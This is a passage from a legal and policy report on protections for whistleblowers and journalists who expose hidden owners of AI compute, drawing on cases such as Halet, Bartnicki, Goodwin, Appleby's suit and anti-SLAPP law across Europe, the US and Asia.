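- whether the person had another effective way to raise the alarm;
- the public interest in the information;
- whether the information is authentic;
- the harm that the disclosure does;
- whether the person acted in good faith;
- how severe the punishment is.

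The Luxembourg appeal court accepted that Halet met most of these criteria, but convicted him because the journalist already had hundreds of similar files from another PwC employee and Halet's documents contained no essential new information. The Court disagreed, because somebody may have to raise an alarm several times before anyone acts. It also noted that ordinary readers can understand a tax return more easily than a complex tax ruling.

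The judgment gives the most weight to information about unlawful acts, less to information about acts that are legal but reprehensible, and the least to information about matters that merely cause public controversy. A court must weigh the public interest in the information against all the harm from disclosing it, including harm to the employer's clients and to professional secrecy, and against the public interest in punishing theft.

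The test case meets most of the criteria fairly well. If the reseller itself invented the false owner, complaining to a manager would be pointless, and the employee could reasonably go outside the company. If a customer deceived the reseller, the employee should normally tell the reseller first. A signed nominee agreement would be good evidence of authenticity, but office gossip would not be enough. Leaking one contract also does much less harm than leaking the whole customer database.

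The level of public interest in a leak depends on what the false owner was used for. Exposing a front for a company on the Entity List would be at the top level if the deal broke the law. Exposing a lawful but secret investor in an AI developer would be at the second or third level, where the employee might still win but could hardly count on it.

When the Court assesses good faith, it gives less protection to people who act from a personal grievance or for financial gain. A tip to an official reward scheme might pass this test, since a government has invited it, but selling the documents to a short-seller probably would not.

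Four of the five dissenting judges objected that the third level is so vague that almost anything could fall into it, even a politician's bank balance. They also worried about professional secrecy. The criticism of vagueness seems right, and it matters to leakers as much as to employers, because an employee has to guess how judges will balance six criteria many years later. Halet waited more than ten years for the Court's ruling after he handed over the documents. The Court awarded him €15,000 in damages and €40,000 of the approximately €77,300 he had claimed for costs.

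### What happened to four leakers

The other PwC employee was Antoine Deltour, an auditor. The day before he left the firm in October 2010, he copied 45,000 pages, including 538 folders of tax rulings. He gave the rulings to the same journalist the next summer. A court gave him a suspended 12-month prison sentence. On appeal, judges accepted that he was a whistleblower when he handed over the files, but not when he took them, because he had not yet decided to make them public.

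Luxembourg's highest court rejected this distinction in January 2018. Protecting people who pass on documents would achieve little if taking them remained a crime. Deltour was then acquitted over the tax files, but his conviction for copying PwC's internal training documents stood, without a sentence. Although he had taken far more than Halet, he did better in the national courts, largely because his leak came first.

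The source of the Panama Papers, "John Doe", has avoided prosecution by staying anonymous rather than through legal protection. The law might not have protected them much. The Court's special protection for whistleblowers depends on a working relationship, and Beri and Baker could not establish whether John Doe was an insider. The EU Directive doesn't excuse someone who commits a separate crime, such as hacking, to get the information.

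Natalie Edwards, a senior adviser at the US Treasury bureau FinCEN, gave a BuzzFeed News reporter confidential reports in which banks had flagged suspicious transactions. BuzzFeed News and ICIJ based their 2020 FinCEN Files investigation on such reports. Edwards saw herself as a whistleblower and had earlier raised concerns through official channels, but disclosing these reports without authority is a federal crime, whatever they reveal. She pleaded guilty, and in 2021 a judge sentenced her to six months in prison.

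US law gave Edwards no public-interest defence. A European court would at least have had to weigh the public interest in what she disclosed. She might still have lost there, because she released many reports about people nobody had charged, and because banks might report less if they expected their suspicions to appear in the press.

### Secrecy and people outside the workplace

The protection is weakest at law firms, which may have the best evidence. The EU Directive does not override legal professional privilege, so a paralegal who reveals a client's confidential communications with a lawyer may be breaking the law even if they expose a false owner. Some of a law firm's files are not privileged, since setting up a company or supplying a nominee director may not count as legal advice. But the rules differ between countries, and a paralegal could easily misjudge what is privileged.

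Bank secrecy is less of an obstacle within the EU. The Directive lists the kinds of secrecy it doesn't override, such as classified information and medical privilege, and bank secrecy isn't among them. A bank employee who properly reports a false owner should therefore be protected. Switzerland is outside the EU, and a bank employee there who reveals a customer's identity can go to prison.

Many employees have also signed secrecy agreements. Senator Grassley's office cites AI companies' alleged use of restrictive severance and non-disclosure agreements as a reason for the bill. Both the bill and the EU Directive would override a contract that took away the employee's rights. This helps in court, but an employee who doesn't know the clause is void may obey it anyway.

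Contractors are better protected in Europe than in America, because the Directive covers them and SB 53 doesn't. Foreign staff are harder to protect. According to Koivula and Koch, the Directive applies regardless of citizenship, but only if EU law governs the working relationship. It normally wouldn't cover a technician with a local contract at a Malaysian data centre, even if the hidden owner is European. Scher suggests offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families, which could help people whose own government is involved.

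Whistleblower laws protect people from retaliation by their employers, so they mostly don't cover local residents. Someone who photographs cooling equipment from a public road doesn't usually need this protection, although a company could still sue over what they publish.

Leaks about ownership that is secret but legal are the hardest to protect. The *Evaluation of the Whistle-blower Protection Directive* by the EESC, an EU advisory body, found that many of the people consulted think the Directive's scope is too narrow, though they were mainly concerned with workplace and social issues. A law that protected any disclosure about ownership would also take privacy away from investors who followed every rule. A better solution would be to decide which owners of AI compute and AI developers must be declared, so that someone who leaks the name of an undeclared owner would be protected for reporting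 a breach of that duty.

### Thirty well-known whistleblowers

Beri and Baker studied how whistleblowers fare in practice, which the laws alone don't show. They drew 30 cases at random from lists by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, a US whistleblower group. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and cover 15 industries. Beri and Baker spent about 90 to 180 minutes on each case filling in 58 fields, using interviews and press reports where they could.

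At least 17 of the 30 whistleblowers (57%) suffered retaliation. The share could be as high as 67%, because there was too little evidence about another three. Employers unjustly dismissed at least 20%, and at least 13% received death threats. Whistleblowing harmed the careers of 43–57% but helped those of 17–30%.

Only four of the 30 are known to have sought anonymity. All four had it at first, but Chelsea Manning and Reality Winner later lost it. The other two, including John Doe, kept it. Four cases are too few to estimate the chance of exposure, and Manning and Winner had both leaked US government secrets, which the state has unusual means to investigate.

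At least 87% of these whistleblowers seem to have had a moral motive, a third also had a grudge, and 27% had a financial motive. Many had more than one. Under the criteria in *Halet*, the third with a grudge might have had trouble proving good faith. The EU Directive requires only that the person had reason to believe the information, which seems better because an employee with a grudge can still leak a genuine contract.

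The sample contains only famous whistleblowers whose reports succeeded. Anonymous sources rarely become famous, so the share of all whistleblowers who are anonymous is almost certainly higher than 13%. The retaliation figure could be too high, because being fired makes a better news story, or too low, because someone whom an employer silenced early would never get onto the list. Beri and Baker acknowledge these limits and point to a study of pharmaceutical whistleblowers that also found mainly moral motives.

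### Rewards, anonymity and innocent people

Even if most whistleblowers act for moral reasons, rewards could still encourage reporting. Only four of the 30 used a legal process that could have paid them, so the sample provides little evidence about the effect of money. Beri and Baker cite a review of experiments in which rewards made people more likely to report wrongdoing. The evidence on whether payment weakens moral motives is mixed. For AI, they suggest paying more than the SEC's 10–30% of penalties if the penalties are not large enough, since employees may be giving up very high salaries. The reward should stay below the penalty, or an employee and an employer could profit by breaking the law together and splitting the money.

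Rewards also attract bad tips. The SEC received about 24,980 tips in the 2024 financial year and made awards to 47 people. These figures give an idea of the sorting involved, but they aren't a success rate, because cases take years and a useful tip may not lead to a penalty large enough for an award. Critics say the SEC's team of 30 to 50 people is too small for this work. Beri and Baker argue that the number of false tips matters less than how often they succeed, because companies have little reason to obey the law if they expect to be punished anyway. That is convincing for companies with good lawyers, but a small compute provider could lose customers as soon as word of an investigation got out, even if the tip was false.

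Authorities can check a tip about ownership against agreements, bank mandates and payments, so even an anonymous tip can be enough to start with. One apparently led Singapore's police to the servers in the Megaspeed case. But investigators may be unable to question an anonymous source, and it is difficult to punish one who lies. The SEC addresses this by letting people report anonymously through a lawyer, who can pass on questions. The EU Directive leaves each country to decide whether authorities must follow up anonymous reports, but it protects an anonymous source who is later identified and requires penalties for anyone who knowingly reports something false.

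Leakers in the chip trade would still find it hard to stay anonymous, because few people see any one contract. Wasil and colleagues note that a covert project can protect itself from whistleblowers by staying small.

Companies also worry that rivals could use a tip to obtain trade secrets, such as prices, customers or the layout of a data centre. The EU Directive allows a whistleblower to disclose a trade secret if this is necessary to reveal a breach, and forbids the authority to use it for anything else. A 2016 US law protects people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer in order to report a suspected crime. Officials and lawyers have little reason to pass the secret to a competitor, but a journalist may publish it. This is a fair argument for whistleblowers normally going to the authorities first, provided that the authorities act.

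Privacy is a stronger objection to bulk leaks than to single reports, because a law firm's archive contains the passports, home addresses and family arrangements of clients who did nothing wrong. Under the Directive, an authority must delete personal data that are plainly irrelevant to the report, but nobody can recall a leaked archive once it has been copied. An employee who takes only the nominee agreement exposes fewer innocent people and would also have a better defence than Deltour had for taking the training documents.

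## Legal protection for journalists who publish ownership records

Journalists usually have stronger protection than their sources, because the law treats publishing a document more leniently than taking it. Édouard Perrin, the French journalist who received tax files from Deltour and Halet, stood trial beside them in Luxembourg, and the courts acquitted him twice. In the United States, Natalie Edwards went to prison for leaking bank reports, but prosecutors did not charge the reporter who received them. Journalists lose much of this protection if they helped to take the document, and even a reporter who has broken no law can face a subpoena or an expensive lawsuit.

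### Receiving and publishing leaked records

The main US precedent is *Bartnicki v. Vopper*, a 2001 Supreme Court case. Someone had illegally recorded a teachers' union president's phone call and left the tape in the mailbox of an opponent of the union, who gave it to radio hosts. They broadcast it. The Court held that the First Amendment protected the broadcast even though the stations had reason to know that the recording was illegal. The information was true and of public concern, and the stations had played no part in the recording.

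Clary, Griffin and colleagues write in *A Journalist's Guide to Reporting on Information Illegally Obtained* that courts have looked closely at when the journalist became involved. One campaign group kept its protection even though it allegedly paid $5,000 for documents three days after they were stolen. In a case decided the year before *Bartnicki*, an appeals court held that a television station could be liable because its reporter had advised a source on making illegal recordings. Suppose an employee of a server reseller offers a reporter some customer files. The reporter can fairly safely ask for files the employee has already copied, but if the reporter asks the employee to go back for the 2024 invoices, a court could treat the reporter as a participant in the copying.

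The Supreme Court left open whether the rule covers trade secrets or purely private matters. The identity of a hidden buyer of restricted chips is a matter of public concern. The reseller's prices and discounts might be trade secrets, but a story about ownership can usually leave them out.

European courts weigh the interests in each case under Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights. In *Fressoz and Roire v. France* (1999), the European Court of Human Rights found that France had violated two journalists' freedom of expression by convicting them after their newspaper published leaked tax assessments of the head of Peugeot during a pay dispute. It ruled this way partly because local taxpayers could already look up his income. In *Stoll v. Switzerland* (2007), the court upheld a fine of 800 francs for publishing a confidential diplomatic paper, partly because the articles were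 misleading and sensational.

In privacy cases, the Court considers how much the story adds to public debate, how prominent the person is, how the reporter got the information and whether it is true. The chairman of a company that buys a billion dollars' worth of chips would have a weak claim, and a nominee who lent their name for a small fee would have a stronger one. An American lawyer can give a reporter a fairly firm answer before publication, while a European lawyer has to predict how judges will weigh these factors.

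Switzerland also belongs to the European Convention on Human Rights but has a much harsher law on bank records. Since 2015, Article 47 of its Banking Act has made it a crime to pass on leaked customer data, punishable by up to three years in prison, with no exception for journalists. In 2022 the Swiss newspaper group Tamedia stayed out of Suisse Secrets, an international investigation of leaked Credit Suisse data, because its reporters risked prosecution. In June 2025 the Zurich authorities searched the home and office of Lukas Hässig, a financial journalist, over articles from 2016. A Swiss reporter who published leaked bank records about a data-centre company would run the same risk. The European Court might eventually rule against a conviction, but that could take as long as it did in Halet's case.

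### Keeping the source's name secret

The main European judgment on protecting journalists' sources, *Goodwin v. United Kingdom* (1996), began with a leak about a company's finances. A source told William Goodwin, a trainee at the magazine *The Engineer*, that the company was in financial trouble and trying to raise a £5 million loan. The information apparently came from a missing copy of the company's confidential business plan. English courts blocked publication, ordered Goodwin to name the source and fined him £5,000 when he refused.

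The European Court held by 11 votes to 7 that the order to name his source violated the journalist's rights. A state may force a journalist to name a source only if an overriding public interest requires it. The company's wish to find a disloyal employee was not enough, especially since the injunction had already kept most of the information out of the press.

The European Media Freedom Act, most of which has applied since August 2025, puts a similar test into EU law. Authorities may not force journalists to reveal sources, or use searches or spyware to identify those sources, unless an overriding public interest justifies it in the particular case. They normally need prior approval from a judge or another independent authority. The Act protects media companies, their staff and people who work closely with them. It may not protect research groups and short-sellers, who have done much of the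 research on hidden chip owners.

The United States has no federal law protecting journalists from having to name their sources, although most states have one, according to the Los Angeles Times' *This veteran TV journalist could go to jail* (2026). In 2017 Catherine Herridge, then at Fox News, reported on an FBI investigation of Yanping Chen, the founder of a Virginia university, over suspected ties to the Chinese military. Chen, who was never charged, sued the government for leaking her records and demanded that Herridge name her source. A judge found that Chen had no other reasonable way to identify the source, and fined Herridge $800 a day for refusing.

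Herridge had paid $14,400, or 18 days of fines, when a judge paused the fine in August 2026 and returned the money, according to Stern (2026), in *Journalists Could Be Forced to Out Their Sources*. The fine will resume if the Supreme Court declines to hear the case. Stern, who works for a press-freedom group, notes that Chen might win as little as $1,000 in damages. That somewhat understates her interest, since she says the leak harmed her reputation and livelihood, and she may have no case without the source's name. The performers' union SAG-AFTRA makes a better criticism. It told the Supreme Court that the lower court had never weighed the value of the reporting, which *Goodwin* would have required.

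If an official leaked a file from the US register of beneficial owners, an American owner named in it could sue the government under the Privacy Act and then subpoena the reporter, as Chen did. Most foreign owners could not, because the Act mainly protects US citizens and permanent residents.

The Justice Department has also pursued journalists' sources. In April 2025 it dropped a policy that had protected reporters' phone records in leak investigations. Under the replacement, reporters should normally get advance notice and subpoenas should be narrow, according to the Associated Press' *Justice Department withdraws subpoenas that sought reporters’ grand jury testimony, sources say* (2026). But reporters cannot enforce these promises in court, as Mondaq's *Media Organizations Face New Risks From DOJ* explains.

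In 2026 the department issued and then withdrew subpoenas to reporters at The Washington Post and The Wall Street Journal. *Government withdraws subpoenas of 3 reporters for The New York Times* (Sisak, Tucker and Neumeister, 2026) reported that it also withdrew three subpoenas to reporters at that paper after admitting legal errors. But in July a magistrate judge recommended rejecting the journalist Matthew Cole's challenge to his subpoena, and the department had already secretly obtained his phone records, according to Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Trump administration targets yet another journalist’s sources*.

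The rules may soon change again, because the Justice Department sent the White House a new draft policy on 1 December 2026. The text is not public, but in *DOJ may make its media policy even worse*, Freedom of the Press Foundation says it expects the draft to make pursuing reporters easier. The group wants Congress to pass the PRESS Act, a federal bill to protect sources.

Journalists can enforce the Privacy Protection Act of 1980, which generally stops the authorities from using a search warrant to seize their notes and documents. The Act makes an exception for journalists suspected of a related crime. Possessing leaked material doesn't usually trigger the exception, but it can if the material concerns national security. A reporter with a reseller's invoices would therefore be much safer than one with a classified estimate of chip smuggling. In January 2026, the FBI searched a Washington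 Post reporter's home in a case about classified information. The Justice Department has long claimed that the Espionage Act applies to journalists who publish defence secrets, and no court has settled whether it does.

### Lawsuits that silence by their cost

A SLAPP is a lawsuit meant to silence public criticism by making it expensive to defend, whether or not the claim has merit. Suppose a small news site names the hidden owner of a compute provider, and the owner sues. The site spends €300,000 on its defence, and the loser has to repay two-thirds of the winner's costs. Even if the site is certain to win, it loses €100,000, probably far more than the story earned. The owner spends €300,000 on lawyers and repays €200,000 of the site's costs, a total of €500,000, which is 0.05% of a billionaire's wealth if they have one billion euros. The site can avoid most of the cost by deleting the article,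 and other editors may decide not to publish at all.

A campaign coalition counted 1,303 SLAPPs in Europe between 2010 and 2024, according to European Law Blog's *Abusing the Courts to Silence the Public*. The count is rough because people disagree about which claims are abusive. Journalists can face such claims even when they quote accurately. Bulgarian campaigners cite an insurer's claim for more than €500,000 against the news site Mediapool, which had published information from a cabinet meeting transcript.

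The EU's 2024 Anti-SLAPP Directive tries to reduce the cost of defending against abusive lawsuits over public participation. A court can dismiss a manifestly unfounded claim early, make the claimant deposit money towards the defendant's costs, and order an abusive claimant to pay those costs. Member states must also provide penalties or similar deterrents and refuse to enforce judgments from abusive lawsuits outside the EU, according to eucrim's *Anti-SLAPP Directive Published*.

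The Directive applies only to civil cases with a cross-border element. It should protect a German newspaper if a Singapore company sues it, but may not if a German company sues it over a purely German story. The protection also depends on how strictly national courts decide whether a claim is unfounded.

Member states had until 7 May 2026 to write the Directive into national law. The table shows where transposition stood at the deadline, based on *Status of the Anti-SLAPP Directive Transpositions at the 7 May 2026 Deadline* (van Houtert and Pasqua, 2026), and the infringement proceedings the European Commission opened on 15 July, based on *Commission Opens Infringement Proceedings Over Anti-SLAPP Directive Transposition* (EAPIL, 2026).

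| Position | Countries |
|---|---|
| Final law by the deadline | Cyprus, France, Latvia, Lithuania, Malta, Slovenia, Sweden |
| Process incomplete at the deadline, but no proceedings in July | Belgium, Croatia, Estonia, Finland, Poland |
| Proceedings opened in July | Austria, Bulgaria, Czechia, Germany, Greece, Hungary, Ireland, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Portugal, Romania, Slovakia, Spain |
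| Not bound by the Directive | Denmark |

Bulgaria has since passed a law that also covers purely domestic cases, according to the Bulgarian news site Pod Tepeto. Some other countries plan to do very little. The Dutch bill, for example, would change only one provision, on security for costs. In November the legal scholar Justin Borg-Barthet told members of the European Parliament that significant gaps remained, according to Scottish Legal News' *Aberdeen academic addresses European Parliament on anti-SLAPP protections*.

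The UK's Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023 covers only SLAPPs about economic crime, and only in England and Wales. It requires court rules that let a judge strike out such a claim before trial unless the claimant shows it is more likely than not to succeed, and that generally protect the defendant from paying the claimant's costs. A story about a hidden owner who laundered money through a shell company should qualify, but one about a secret but lawful investor in an AI developer probably would not.

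### Appleby's claim against the Guardian and the BBC

About half of the Paradise Papers, some 6.8 million documents, came from the offshore law firm Appleby, according to *The Duty to Hack, Steal and Betray Confidences* (Wragg, 2018). On 4 December 2017, a month after the first stories, Appleby sued the BBC and the Guardian in London for breach of confidence. It wanted damages and a permanent injunction, as the High Court judge Rose (2018) recorded. It did not accuse either organisation of stealing the files.

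Tobitt's *Guardian and BBC settle Paradise Papers dispute with offshore law firm Appleby* reports that Appleby sued only the Guardian and the BBC, although 96 media organisations had worked on the leak. The New York Times was another partner, but in the US Appleby would have had to overcome the First Amendment protection recognised in *Bartnicki v. Vopper*. English law was more favourable to Appleby because a newspaper that knowingly receives confidential papers can owe a duty to keep them confidential, unless a stronger public interest justifies publication.

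Appleby argued that the stories were not in the public interest. The Guardian and the BBC said they had revealed matters of the highest public interest that would otherwise have stayed secret, according to Cayman Compass' *Appleby, Guardian, BBC settle breach of confidence lawsuit*. They seem to have had the better argument, because voters may want to change a law that allows an arrangement they dislike, though that wouldn't justify publishing every client's file.

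Appleby also demanded documents that the reporters had used. It said its main aim was to understand which confidential and privileged papers had been taken (Appleby, 2018). That aim was reasonable because a law firm has duties to its clients, but the files could also have helped Appleby identify the source.

The January 2018 hearing shows how costs build up before a court considers the merits. Six barristers appeared, two for each party, although the hearing dealt only with which court should hear the case. The parties settled on 4 May. The BBC and the Guardian explained which documents might have supported their stories, without giving up the right to keep reporting. Appleby said it was now clear that the vast majority of the documents of interest came from a business it no longer owned, and so were not legally privileged (O'Neill 2018, *"Paradise Papers" Law Firm, UK Media Houses Settle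 Legal Tussle*).

Calling this a SLAPP seems too strong, given Appleby's duties to its clients. But like a SLAPP, it forced two large publishers to pay lawyers for five months, which a small publisher might not have been able to afford. Because the case settled, no court decided whether the stories were lawful, so the next British newspaper that obtains a law firm's archive has no judgment to rely on. The 2023 Act might not help either, because a court could decide that stories about lawful tax planning don't concern economic crime.

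### The right to search

Legal protection for publishing ownership records does not help a reporter who cannot get them. The First Amendment would have protected Jacob Silverman in publishing the list of X's investors if somebody had given it to him, but he needed a judge to unseal it. The amendment also gives no general right to government records. In 2013 the Supreme Court allowed Virginia, which has more data centres than any other state, to limit its freedom-of-information law largely to its own citizens and media that reach the state. An independent researcher in London may therefore have no right to see a Virginia county's correspondence with a developer.

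The European Court of Human Rights recognised a limited right of access to state records in *Magyar Helsinki Bizottság v. Hungary* (2016). This right can help journalists and campaign groups who need existing records to inform the public. Unlike an open register of beneficial owners, it does not let them browse for owners they have no reason to suspect.

Data-protection law also restricts what reporters can do with the names they obtain. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation covers directors, shareholders and beneficial owners, but not companies as such. It normally requires anyone who obtains personal data to inform the people concerned. Reporters can't do this for everybody in a secret archive, so the regulation requires member states to make exemptions for journalism. These exemptions differ by country.

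Courts may treat a searchable database less favourably than an article. Two Finnish companies published the incomes of 1.2 million people, taken from public tax records, and offered the figures by text message. Finland banned publication on that scale, and the European Court of Human Rights upheld the ban in 2017, finding that bulk publication added little to public debate. A story about one hidden owner is therefore much safer than an online list of everybody in a reseller's files. ICIJ leaves emails and contracts out of its public database, which should make the database easier to defend.

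### Privacy, fair trials, security and mistakes

People named in leaked files may have good reasons to object. In *Bloomberg v. ZXC* (2022), the UK Supreme Court considered an article based on a confidential letter from investigators about a businessman who had not been charged. It held that people can generally expect privacy about a criminal investigation until they are charged. Bloomberg had to pay £25,000. A British reporter with a police file on a chip buyer might therefore have to leave the investigation out of a story about who owns the company. This protects innocent people but also keeps the public from learning that an inquiry has stalled.

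Reporting after an arrest can also make a fair trial harder. British law punishes publications that create a substantial risk of serious prejudice to active proceedings. A court may exclude a leaked email that looks damning, but jurors could already have read it. Delaying publication of one detail is usually better than suppressing the whole story.

National security is a good reason to leave out some facts. The address and power supply of a military data centre could help an attacker, but the name of the company that owns it usually reveals much less. Officials can also use secrecy to avoid embarrassment, so a court should ask what harm publishing a particular detail would do.

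Mistaken identity is probably the most common danger in ownership stories. The chairman of RiCloud AI's parent shares the name Li Qiang with many other people, and one of them could lose a job or a bank account over a wrong match. English law protects a publisher who reasonably believed that a story was in the public interest, even if it turns out to be wrong. This encourages careful reporting but can leave someone who was misidentified without damages. Anti-SLAPP laws should not block that person's claim.

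### The murder of Daphne Caruana Galizia

The Maltese journalist Daphne Caruana Galizia investigated offshore companies connected to her country's government. She faced more than 40 civil and criminal defamation cases when a car bomb killed her on 16 October 2017. The Anti-SLAPP Directive is informally known as "Daphne's Law".

She had written about 17 Black, a Dubai company, without publicly identifying its owner. Thirteen months after her death, Reuters and the *Times of Malta* named businessman Yorgen Fenech as the owner. Prosecutors charged him in 2019 with complicity in her murder, which he denied. She had also reported allegations that a Panamanian company, Egrant, belonged to the prime minister's wife. A magistrate's inquiry later found no evidence for the allegations.

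Laws that limit lawsuits and protect sources can't prevent violence. Sharing files with other journalists gives some protection, because killing one reporter no longer ends the investigation. After a car bomb killed Daphne Caruana Galizia, journalists from 18 news organisations continued her work. Sharing helps less if the attacker wants revenge, or if the reporter is the only person who knows a local source.

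### Reporting from Singapore, Malaysia and China

A reporter investigating AI compute in Singapore, Malaysia or China has none of the European or American protections described above. None of these countries is a party to the European Convention, and their courts do not have to follow *Bartnicki* or *Goodwin*. They also have no counterpart to the EU's Anti-SLAPP Directive.

In Singapore, a minister can order a publisher to attach a correction to an article before any court has ruled on it. In December 2024, Bloomberg published an article about secrecy in sales of expensive houses there, including the use of trusts. The government issued a correction order, and two ministers sued Bloomberg and its reporter for defamation. A story about who really owns a data centre could lead to a similar dispute.

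In 2015, Malaysia suspended two of The Edge group's newspapers for three months over their reports on 1MDB, a state fund whose money had passed through companies with concealed owners. A court overturned the suspension, but only after about two months. Malaysian officials can also make it a crime to publish a document by classifying it under the Official Secrets Act.

Legal risks are greatest in China, even for someone who only looks up owners. In 2014 a Shanghai court sentenced Peter Humphrey, a British corporate investigator, to two and a half years in prison for illegally obtaining personal information. Since July 2023, the country's anti-espionage law has also covered documents and data related to "national security and interests", which could include records of restricted chips.

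A foreign newspaper can reduce its own risk by publishing from New York, because American courts won't enforce a foreign defamation judgment that falls short of First Amendment standards. But it may still need someone in Shanghai to search the company register or someone in Malaysia to visit a data centre, and American courts cannot protect that person from arrest.
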